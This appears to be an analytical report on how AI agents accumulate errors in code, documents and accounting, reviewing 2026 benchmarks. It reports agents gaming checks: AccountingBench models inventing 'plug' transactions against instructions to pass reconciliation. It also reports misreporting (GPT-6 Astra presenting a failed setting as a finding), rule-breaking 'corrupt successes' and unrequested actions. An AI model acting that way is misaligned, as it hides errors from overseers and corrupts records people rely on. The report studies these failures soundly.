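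The acceptance rate can be much higher in practice. Watanabe and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 changes that people had submitted using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Those people could choose which changes to submit and improve them after criticism, so the figure describes agents and people working together. An accepted change may still add technical debt, because the maintainer missed it or knowingly allowed it.

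In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark they built around the maintainer's decision. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the graders use hidden tests and a list of criteria that a maintainer of the project wrote. The criteria cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's conventions.

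The October 2026 version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and stricter criteria. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task. The instructions are deliberately informal, so the agent has to work out much of what the project needs. For example, the request may describe a bug in one place when similar code elsewhere has the same bug, and a thorough agent fixes both. An office agent faces the same problem when it corrects a wrong tax code after the error has spread to other records.

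| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on the newer version.

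A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and every other change gets a weighted score that may be below 100%, so these scores aren't acceptance rates. Opus 5.5 must therefore have met all the essential criteria in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in more. Even so, a large share of the best models' changes would probably need more work before a careful maintainer accepted them.

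The weaker models' scores fell much more on the new version than those of the two leaders. Kimi K3 was about ten points behind Opus 5.5 on the old tasks and almost 28 points behind on the new ones. Several things about the tasks changed at once, so it's impossible to say how much of the wider gap is due to thoroughness. But a firm that chose a cheaper model because of its scores on simple, fully specified tasks could be taking on more technical debt than it expects.

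Human programmers might not score 100% either. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, and Cognition's reviewers often found cases that the original programmers had overlooked. Cognition has not published a score for human programmers working from the same informal instructions, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would leave a project in a worse state than the programmer it replaced would.

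### Agents that repay old debt

Agents also reduce the work of fixing old compromises. In the invoice example, replacing the copied code took a programmer five days. If an agent could do it overnight and a programmer needed half a day to check the result, the firm would recover that half day with the next change to the code. Firms could then justify fixing compromises that they have put up with for years.

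There is some evidence that agents can do this kind of work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", which move a program to a different language, framework or system. Old programs often stay in use because migrating them costs too much, so making migration feasible could be worth more than a lot of tidier new code. But Anthropic sells the models, and an announcement of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed or how well the new code has worked since.

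Agents can also find old faults that people have missed. While Cognition was checking its benchmark, an agent found a security flaw in code that one of the projects had already adopted. A person confirmed the flaw, and Cognition then reported it to the maintainers. A third piece of evidence is that GPT 5.4 improved code under the anti-slop prompt, though this is one model with one set of instructions.

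Rewriting code also has risks. Orlanski and colleagues cite recent studies, including one by Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in which models that refined or refactored code introduced defects that the tests didn't catch. Old code often handles undocumented odd cases, such as a customer whose invoices must never show a discount. If no test covers that case, an agent can remove it while making the program shorter and clearer, and the program's erosion and verbosity scores will both improve. An agent that cleans up thousands of functions therefore needs better tests than the old code probably has. Agents can write tests too, but an agent that misunderstands the discount rule is likely to write a test with the same mistake.

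He and colleagues suggest that teams schedule time for refactoring when measures of code quality get worse, and require more tests as the code grows. They also propose that coding tools slow themselves down when a project becomes too complex. Some version of this seems necessary, because agents in SlopCodeBench rarely kept their code in order when the instructions only asked for new features. A firm could test this cheaply, for example by having an agent spend every fifth session only on cleaning up code, and comparing the cost of later changes with that of a similar project without those sessions.

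Cunningham also thought that revising the mature parts of the program was key to understanding it, and each member of his team knew at least roughly how all of it worked. A firm may lose that understanding if agents do the rewriting, because a programmer who approves an agent's rewrite in half a day learns much less about the code than one who spends five days making it. The loss may not matter while agents make all the later changes, but it will when an agent can't find a fault and a person has to look for it in code that nobody on the staff has worked on.

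## What do agent benchmarks say about error rates, and what do they leave out?

How often a firm needs someone to hunt for a fault depends partly on how often its agents introduce one. The error rates people usually quote come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of grading the results. It would usually be a mistake to infer from a 95% benchmark score that an agent gets 5% of its work wrong, and so to set e = 5% in the stock model.

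### Tasks, actions and records

A success score is the share of tasks that pass, while e in the stock model is the chance that a single edit makes a correct record wrong. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many actions a task takes. If a task takes 20 actions, mistakes are independent, and any mistake fails the task with no chance of recovery, then a 95% success score means (1 − e)^20 = 0.95, so e is 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%.

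The estimated error rate depends heavily on those assumptions. An agent with the same 95% score would make a mistake in about 1.3% of its actions if it fixed 80% of its mistakes before they mattered. The rate would be 2.5% if it never fixed any but each failed task contained ten mistakes.

An agent can fail a task without leaving a wrong record. One that gives up on an invoice leaves the ledger unchanged, and in APIFlow-Bench most failed runs on the longest chains left the system in the correct state. An agent can also pass a task and leave a wrong record that the grader didn't check. So an agent that fails five tasks in a hundred may leave no wrong records or dozens.

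Some benchmark scores can't be converted into error rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models on long office projects with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in June 2026, which means its work compared well with that of other models, but the rating doesn't measure how many errors the work contained.

### Scores in the second half of 2026

One of the highest recent scores comes from the technology analysis firm Signal65. Shrout (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 on Signal65 PINNACLE*, describes a test of 280 office jobs, each running for 80 or more rounds of tool use. Software grades the results against an answer key. Other tests give much lower scores. EChai Ventures reposted results from AutomationBench, the automation company Zapier's benchmark. OpenAI published scores on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. The Center for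 AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects such as architecture, graphic design and data analysis. A project counts as a success if human judges consider the agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's.

| Benchmark | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal65 PINNACLE, office jobs | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 98.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 72.6% |
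| AutomationBench | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 41.4% |
| Remote Labor Index, freelance projects | Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

The models differ, but most of this spread probably comes from the tasks and the grading. There is no single error rate for AI agents, so a firm that wants to know how often its agents make mistakes has to measure them on its own work.

Fable 5.1 failed four of the 280 office jobs. At 80 rounds per job, and on the same assumptions as before, that would be one fatal mistake in about 5,600 rounds. All four failures were among the 120 jobs that used messy company data. The agent completed all 160 jobs on well-organised data, though its true failure rate on such jobs could still be nearly 2%. By Shrout's calculation, a firm that gave the agent 10,000 jobs a month would have about 140 failures to catch.

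For customer service, Shrout estimates that Fable 5.1 would complete 94% of three-step workflows. This estimate is rough because the number of steps is an assumption. The test also included questions with no answer in the documents. Fable 5.1 invented an answer to 0.7% of them, compared with 7.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Invented answers are especially likely to become silent errors because, as Shrout points out, they arrive in the expected format and are passed to the next step.

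Scores on public tasks can also overstate how well a model performs. Mercor, which sells evaluations, wrote new tasks to extend GDPval, a public benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on Mercor's. Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five models listed, 78.6%, but the highest on the new tasks, 65.3%. The scores may have dropped because the new tasks are harder, though that wouldn't by itself explain why the ranking changed. Some models may have trained on the public tasks or on very similar ones.

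### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In its October test, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders applied the standards they use for employees, broken down into a list of requirements for each task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

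In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center.

Fable 5.2 missed 18% of the requirements and failed every task. These figures are compatible, since a model with an 82% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements would meet all of them only about 2% of the time. Neither figure measures the chance of error per edit.

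In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then wrongly reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The setting was easy to fix, but someone who read only the finding would have had no reason to check it.

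Before publishing, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch has partly automated that task in its daily work. Removing easy tasks is a sensible way to keep a benchmark difficult, but the benchmark then stops measuring a task at about the time people start handing it to agents. After that, the occasional bad chart goes into real work without affecting the score.

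In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the weak spots of the newest models are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Epoch's November results partly support him. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Both are failures of judgement. But Mollick was describing his own use of the model, and a person is unlikely to notice an error rate of one edit in 200 just by using it.

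### Succeeding every time

A firm that has an agent reconcile its accounts every month needs it to succeed every month, so an average success rate isn't enough. Researchers measure this reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once, so an unreliable agent can still score well on it.

If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, Wang and colleagues give this estimate:

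pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain only successes, so pass^4 is about 21%. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts, would be the single-attempt success rate p raised to the power k. In practice it is usually higher, because some tasks are harder than others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that pass^k is at least p^k when attempts share conditions such as the difficulty of the task, and suggests using the gap between the two to detect such conditions. GPT-4o, an old model, succeeded in 61% of single attempts on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026).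 Its success rate fell to 25% when it had to succeed in all of eight attempts, but would have fallen to about 2% if the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent.

The tasks an agent can handle are also shorter if it must succeed several times in a row. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR (2026) typically runs each task eight times. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría (2026), who analyzed these runs and found that requiring four successes in a row instead of one shortened the horizon by a factor of 2.33 in METR's older data and 2.39 in the newer data. An agent with a two-hour horizon for a single success would therefore have a horizon of about 51 minutes for four in a row.

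If the chance of failure per minute had been constant and the same for every task, the horizon would have been a quarter as long. The smaller drop suggests that agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, also cited by Zhao, found that all attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

An agent that processes 1,000 different invoices with a 95% success rate will fail on about 50 of them, whether or not the failures cluster like this. But repeated failures of the same kind are easier to track down, as with the vendor filter.

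### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked beyond repeated success and measured four aspects of reliability:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy it keeps when someone rewords the instructions, a tool fails or the data arrives in a different format.
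- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm that does.

One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, five times each. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but an earlier study had found errors in 24 of them. Every model's accuracy improved without those tasks, so some of the failures counted in benchmark scores evidently come from errors in the benchmark.

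Over two years of releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA. Models became much better at judging how confident to be, but their consistency barely improved.

Newer models may still make fewer errors than older ones, because Rabanser and colleagues deliberately defined reliability so that it doesn't depend on accuracy. If p is an agent's success rate on one task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five attempts scores a perfect 1, and if it improves to three successes out of five, its score drops to 0.04.

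The safety score is more relevant to small errors, because it takes severity into account:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If an agent commits one low-severity violation in each of eight tasks out of 100, its score is 1 − 0.08 × 0.25, or 0.98. An agent with two high-severity violations in 100 tasks gets the same score. The formula therefore adds up small violations across tasks, always counting four low-severity violations as equal to one high-severity violation. That ratio is a choice, and it would be far too low if the high-severity violation were a deleted database.

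Only the worst violation in a task counts, so an agent that makes ten minor mistakes in one customer's booking scores the same as an agent that makes one. This is a serious gap for studying accumulation, although it makes sense for Rabanser and colleagues, who wanted to find out how bad failures can get. They also left safety out of the overall reliability score so that a good average couldn't hide a rare disaster.

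Newer models broke the rules much less often, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. On τ-bench the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The severity ratings are some evidence that small errors outnumber large ones, but Rabanser and colleagues didn't add up the money involved, so the ratings don't show whether the small or the large errors cost more. The counts are also less certain because a language model judged the violations.

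### Passing a task by breaking a rule

An agent can reach the right result in the wrong way, such as by changing a booking correctly without checking the customer's identity. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this a corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*. They had three models attempt each of τ-bench's airline and online shop tasks four times, and used GPT-5 to check every conversation for violations. A run counted as clean only if the agent followed the company's policy, described that policy and the customer's data correctly, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

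| Model | Shop: passed | Shop: passed cleanly | Airline: passed | Airline: passed cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. Mistral looked better than Kimi on the shop tasks until Cao and colleagues removed the corrupt successes. GPT-5 passed 58% of the shop tasks in all four attempts, but passed only 24% cleanly in all four.

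Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks and agreed with GPT-5's verdict in 94% to 95% of them. This suggests that GPT-5 raised few false alarms, but they checked only runs it had flagged, so they could not tell how many violations it had missed. All three models are also old now, and violation rates have probably fallen, as they did in Rabanser and colleagues' tests.

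Many of these violations were false statements about policy or data, which would not put a wrong entry in a database. They made up 35% of GPT-5's violations on the airline tasks, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's. A customer who hears the wrong refund rule may lose money, but the airline's booking records can still be right. Other violations are closer to the errors in the supplier file. GPT-5 repeatedly promised to do something after the customer had confirmed it and then didn't do it, and Mistral made arithmetic mistakes in refunds. Cao and colleagues counted every violation as equally bad, so their figures measure how often agents broke rules but not how much harm they did.

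They also came close to counting unrequested changes. For tasks with a list of expected actions, they checked whether the agent had done anything else. GPT-5 had flagged 171 harmful or forbidden actions, and in 155 of those cases the agent had done something that wasn't on the list. An extra action isn't always an error, though, because some task descriptions left out legitimate ways to solve the problem. The count also doesn't show how many records the agent changed. Comparing the whole database before and after the task, as Anchor does for unrelated records, comes closer to measuring that.

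A passing result can hide small errors. Judges who rate a freelance report as equal to a professional's may not record that one of its dates is wrong. Even a strict grader catches errors only in what it checks. A benchmark that checks only the amount and supplier on each invoice will pass an agent that gets both right but files every invoice under the wrong department.

### A clean start for every task

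Even a benchmark that recorded every small fault would usually miss how faults accumulate, because most benchmarks restore the original files and databases before each task. Signal65, for example, generates a new environment for every run. Resetting gives every model the same problem, lets researchers run thousands of tasks at once, and keeps one bad run from affecting the next.

But a wrong tax code that an agent enters in one benchmark task is gone before the next one starts, so it can't mislead the agent later or spread to a tax summary, and nobody gets the chance to find it. Wang and colleagues point out that the formula for pass^k is valid only if earlier attempts leave the outside state unchanged for later ones. A pass^12 of 90% would therefore not mean that an agent has a 90% chance of correctly completing a year of monthly reconciliations, because each month's accounts would include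 any mistakes from the month before.

Signal65's messy data contains duplicates, half-finished migrations and contradictory entries, much like a file in which errors have built up for years, so the results hint at how agents might perform on such a file. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored 18 points lower on this data than on well-organised data. Fable 5.1 scored only 3.3 points lower, and Opus 5 scored 5.8 points higher. If the two sets of jobs are otherwise comparable, some agents make more errors in a file that already has many, while stronger ones are affected little or not at all. In the stock model, e would then rise with x for the weaker agents, and their files would get worse faster than the equation predicts.

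## What happens to documents and accounts that agents edit again and again?

In the DELEGATE-52 experiment, Laban and colleagues left each error in the document for the next edit. Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers, did the same with a company's accounts. In both tests, models did well at first and much worse later. A few large losses caused most of the damage in DELEGATE-52, but the Penrose Labs test doesn't show how large the individual losses were.

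### Twenty edits to one document

DELEGATE-52 covers 52 kinds of text file that people use at work, including ledgers, recipes, film subtitles, crystal structures and weaving patterns. Laban and colleagues collected 310 sets of real documents, usually six for each kind, with 2,000 to 5,000 tokens in each set. For each set, they wrote several edits that a user might ask for, along with instructions for reversing them. One edit converted the amounts in a non-profit's ledger to euros.

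The model received the documents, one instruction, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files it didn't need. A new session with no memory of the edit then received an instruction to reverse it. A perfect model would restore the original, so Laban and colleagues could score the result without writing a correct answer for every edit. The next edit started from the restored document. Each run had ten round trips, or 20 edits.

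Each kind of file had its own program, which compared the result with the original and scored it out of 100. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. The recipe program accepts 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g, but not 800 g.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
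| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but Kimi was 16 points ahead after 20, so a company that ran only a short test would have had no reason to prefer Kimi.

The kind of file mattered a lot, and models generally did better on repetitive, structured files than on ordinary prose. Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for delegated work on a kind of file if it still scored at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level for only 11 of the 52 kinds. Python files were the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved them essentially without loss. Preserving a program is easier than extending it well, though, and the agents' code in SlopCodeBench became messier as they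 extended it.

### Large drops and small ones

Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. They conclude that the models were not suffering "death by a thousand cuts", and readers can calculate from their figures how much damage the smaller drops did.

| Model | Runs with at least one large drop | Points lost in large drops | Points lost in smaller drops |
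|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 50% | 26.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 55% | 26.4 | 6.3 |
| GPT 4.1 | 80% | 49.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT 4o | 96% | 89.6 | 4.1 |

These losses add up to more than the final loss because documents sometimes regained points in a later round. If small drops made up the same share of the final loss, they would account for about 2.6 points of it with Gemini and 5.4 points with GPT 5.4.

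Either way, small drops caused only a minor part of the damage. Mistakes that people would tolerate probably caused even less, because the last column includes drops of up to 10 points, and few firms would tolerate losing 8% of a ledger. In addition, 62% of Gemini's runs got through all 20 edits without a large drop, whereas many small, independent mistakes would have spread the losses fairly evenly over the rounds. The strong form of the thesis looks wrong for this kind of editing when nobody corrects the results.

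But a large drop may consist of many small mistakes. Suppose a model misreads the date format while merging a ledger and gets 15 dates out of 100 wrong. That could count as one critical failure, even though the firm might tolerate any one of the wrong dates. As with the vendor filter, someone could count either one error or many. The losses cluster in a few rounds, which suggests shared causes of this kind, but the published analysis counts bad rounds and not the separate mistakes within them.

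Better models also scored higher almost entirely because they avoided large drops. Across all 19 models, large drops removed between 19 and 94 points per run, while smaller drops removed between 3 and 8. Laban and colleagues likewise conclude that stronger models weren't better at avoiding small errors. The comparison makes the weakest models look better than they were, because their documents soon had little intact content left to lose. Even so, if later models mainly reduce the large failures, small errors will make up a growing share of the total loss as that total shrinks. That share was 4% for GPT 4o and 19% for GPT 5.4, though it didn't rise steadily, since GPT 5 was at 7%.

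Correcting errors could change the balance much sooner. If someone caught and undid 84% of the points Gemini lost in large drops but none of its smaller losses, the large and small losses would do equal damage. For GPT 5.4, the figure is 76%. Which kind does more damage therefore depends on how much easier large losses are to notice.

Stronger models mostly damaged documents in ways that are harder to notice than a missing page. Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The rest was content that was still there but wrong. Asking another model to look for damage may not help much. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate how closely damaged documents matched the originals, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the actual scores among documents that had roughly kept their length.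 Model judges also tended to overrate documents that looked similar to the originals but contained serious errors.

### Lost points and actual harm

The scores can make a serious error look small because they don't measure harm. Suppose a recipe has ten ingredients with equal weight in the score. Quadrupling the butter ruins the dish, but it lowers the score by at most 4 points and so counts as a small error. Deleting all the tips lowers the score by 20 points and counts as a critical failure, although the cook may not need them. In a ledger of 200 payments, one wrong bank account number would barely affect the score.

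Some small errors don't affect the score at all. Suppose a model files a train ticket under office supplies when it splits a ledger by type of expense. Merging the files back into date order restores the original ledger, so the score misses the mistake. In an office, people use the edited version, and the travel budget would be wrong. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not show that the first edit was done well. They also had GPT 5.4 check a sample of individual edits, and it judged that models had carried out only part of the instruction in about one case in six. A half-finished edit is easier to reverse, so the scores probably overstate how well the models worked.

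The scoring programs also have to ignore harmless differences such as extra spaces, and a program that is too forgiving can miss a real error. Laban and colleagues tested for this by deleting parts of documents and checking that the score fell by at least the share deleted. This is a good test of whether the programs detect missing content, but it is weaker evidence that they would detect a single wrong digit.

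Because of these gaps, the experiment probably undercounts small errors by an unknown amount, but the large losses are still real. For a better comparison, the owners of the documents would need to say how much each error would have harmed them.

### Longer files, more edits and tools

Laban and colleagues tested a few OpenAI models further to see what made the damage worse. In tests on five kinds of file, GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's final score in the main experiment from 71.5 to 77.8. The improvement after the first two edits was only 0.4 points, so a short test would have missed most of this effect too.

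Some runs continued for 100 edits. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 edits to 58.7 after 100, with no sign of leveling off. The score would have fallen much further, to about 21, if every block of 20 edits had destroyed the same share of the remaining content as the first.

Repetition probably explains much of the difference, because the longer runs repeated the same few edits. In another experiment, GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1 when it repeated a single edit and its reversal for ten rounds, and at 66.9 when the edits varied. An agent that makes the same update to a file every month may therefore do much less damage than one that gets a different request every day.

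In the main experiment, models rewrote the documents directly, without tools, so they weren't agents in the usual sense. Laban and colleagues also gave four of the models a basic harness that could read and write files and run Python code. The models' final scores were about 6 points lower on average with the harness, and 3 points lower for GPT 5.4. The harness made the models process two to five times as much input, and they often rewrote whole files even though they could in principle have changed a single line.

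In May 2026, after the results had attracted wide attention, Microsoft published a clarification by the researchers, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification, specialized tools and human oversight. Microsoft gives no figures for how much these measures help.

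*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that the harness matters. It tested agents on 210 tasks with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. GPT-5.5 completed 13.8% of the tasks when it could use only a fixed set of document tools, and 67.1% in OpenAI's Codex with written guidance on handling each format. A poor result with a basic harness is therefore weak evidence of what the same model can do in a good one.

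The DELEGATE-52 figures also come from models dating from spring 2026 or earlier. Scores were rising fast at the time, from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4 in 16 months. The finding that damage is concentrated in a few rounds may remain true for longer than the final scores, since it held for all 19 models, though newer models could fail in a different pattern.

### A year of monthly accounts

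AccountingBench, which Penrose released in 2025, is closer to the work of the agent at the supplier firm. *Can LLMs Do Accounting?* describes the test, in which models had to close the books of a real software company using a year of data from its payment processor, company cards, payroll system and bank. Closing the books means recording and classifying the month's transactions and checking that the balances agree with outside records. Each model started each month with the accounts it had left the month before.

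Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's results. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants' balances, but later in the year they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes put transactions in the wrong category, or recorded them before understanding the source data, and then had trouble correcting the mistakes.

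The models had to pass reconciliation checks along the way, and they found ways to do so with wrong accounts. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, a commenter quotes Penrose's explanation that models could invent transactions, or bring in unrelated ones, until the numbers matched, even though Penrose had explicitly told them not to. Human bookkeepers sometimes do something similar, and another commenter says accountants call such an entry a "plug".

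A plug, an entry made up to force the accounts to balance, hides an error that a check would have caught. Large missing entries will therefore attract attention at month-end only if whoever reconciles the accounts reports the mismatch. If the agent that lost the entries also does the reconciliation, it may hide a large error as easily as a small one.

AccountingBench shows that errors can carry over and grow in real accounts, but not whether there were many errors or few. A balance can be off by half a million dollars because of thousands of misclassified card payments or one large contract recorded in the wrong place. The published summary compares balances and doesn't break the gap down into individual errors. The test also covered only one company, and the models tested are more than a year old.

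Small errors were common in the accounting work of that period. Public Accountant also describes a test by Digits, an accounting software company, on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses. None of the 19 general-purpose models categorized more than 70% of the transactions correctly, so each made at least 5,300 errors. Digits sells a competing product, and accountants can reasonably disagree about some categories. Still, a firm that would tolerate one typical mistake, such as a restaurant bill filed under office expenses, might regret 5,000 of them.

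Newer models still have trouble with accounting tasks. In Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, published in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of nine models, meeting 56.4% of the experts' criteria on a typical attempt. Muse Spark 1.1 had the most fully correct solutions, but it solved only 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. A test by the software vendor DualEntry produced a higher top score, 77.3% across 101 accounting workflows, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. Neither result shows whether a 2026 model would still drift over a year, because the tasks in each test were independent of one another.

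Results look much better when accountants use AI as a tool and remain in charge of the books. Public Accountant reports on a study by Stanford and MIT researchers of firms with AI bookkeeping software. Accountants who used the software closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner on average and moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. Their ledgers were 12% more detailed, and quality did not fall.

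The Stanford and MIT result is evidence from working firms that AI bookkeeping doesn't have to make accounts worse. The accountants spent less time typing, so they had more time to check. But the result doesn't show that human supervision removes the drift that Penrose found, because the two studies used different software and measured different things. Accountants who adopt AI may also be better organized than those who don't, and a more detailed ledger can contain more errors.

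### Correct edits that damage the rest of the file

Two benchmarks from 2026 test single edits in more detail and check whether the agent left the rest of the file unchanged. They reveal small errors that a comparison of content or balances could easily miss.

In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested three products, WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex, on OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 tasks with spreadsheets, presentations and documents. On the 50 easy tasks, Codex made the requested change every time, but eight of its files failed the full check. In all eight, a hidden worksheet had become visible. This might be harmless, or it might show a client a list that a firm meant to keep private.

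Some of WorkBuddy's errors on the medium tasks would have been harder to spot:

- A spreadsheet showed the right average, but it no longer responded when the source data changed. The person running the test found that the agent had replaced the formula with a fixed number.
- The agent changed a rule so that flights at least 15 minutes late counted as delayed, but left a flight that was exactly 15 minutes late marked as on time.
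- It changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance and dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice.

The fixed number is an especially good example of an error that does harm only later. The report is correct when the manager checks it but becomes wrong the next time somebody updates the data. Among the medium tasks where WorkBuddy met every requirement for the requested change, 8 of 45 files still failed the full check, as did 5 of 49 for Codex.

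None of the products passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which required consistent changes to a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. This overstates how badly they did, because one failed requirement out of many was enough to fail a task. Their average scores were between 44 and 51 out of 100. The automatic checker also made mistakes, such as rejecting a chart because the agent had entered the exact approved figure and the reference answer had rounded it. Wu and Wu had no independent human reviewers, so their results are more useful as a list of possible errors than as an estimate of how often those errors happen.

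The checker in DocOps has better evidence behind it. A human reviewer agreed with 122 of 128 of its decisions, and it caught 174 of 180 faults that Jiang and colleagues deliberately introduced. Jiang and colleagues found that agents often paid attention only to how a file looked. For example, an agent might turn a working table into plain text that looks the same, or break a formula while changing the cell next to it. *WordEval* (2026) gives a similar example from Microsoft Word, where an agent typed bullet characters instead of creating a list, so the page looks right but the next person who adds an item won't get a bullet.

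As the tasks in DocOps got longer, agents' success rates fell most on spreadsheets. Excel had the highest success rate of the four formats on single edits, but only 5.8% of attempts succeeded on longer workflows in one file, compared with 23.3% for PDFs. These averages include several small models. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the parts of a spreadsheet depend on each other. A misplaced page in a PDF usually leaves the other pages intact, while one broken reference in a workbook can change totals on several sheets.

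### Limiting what an edit may change

One remedy is to state in advance what an edit may change, and have ordinary software refuse anything else. In *REVGUARD*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) built such a system for documents. Before the agent starts, a model turns the user's request into a contract that names the version of the document the agent has read, the files it may change, the maximum number of lines it may alter and the text that must survive. A second model reviews the contract. The agent then prepares its edit, and a program saves the edit only if it meets the contract. The agent can't loosen the contract once it has started.

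The version number protects against a common way of losing work. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's entry, a purchasing manager adds a note to it, and the agent then saves its own updated copy. That copy overwrites the note, even though the agent made exactly the change it was asked for. Under a contract, the program would detect from the version number that the entry had changed and reject the outdated copy.

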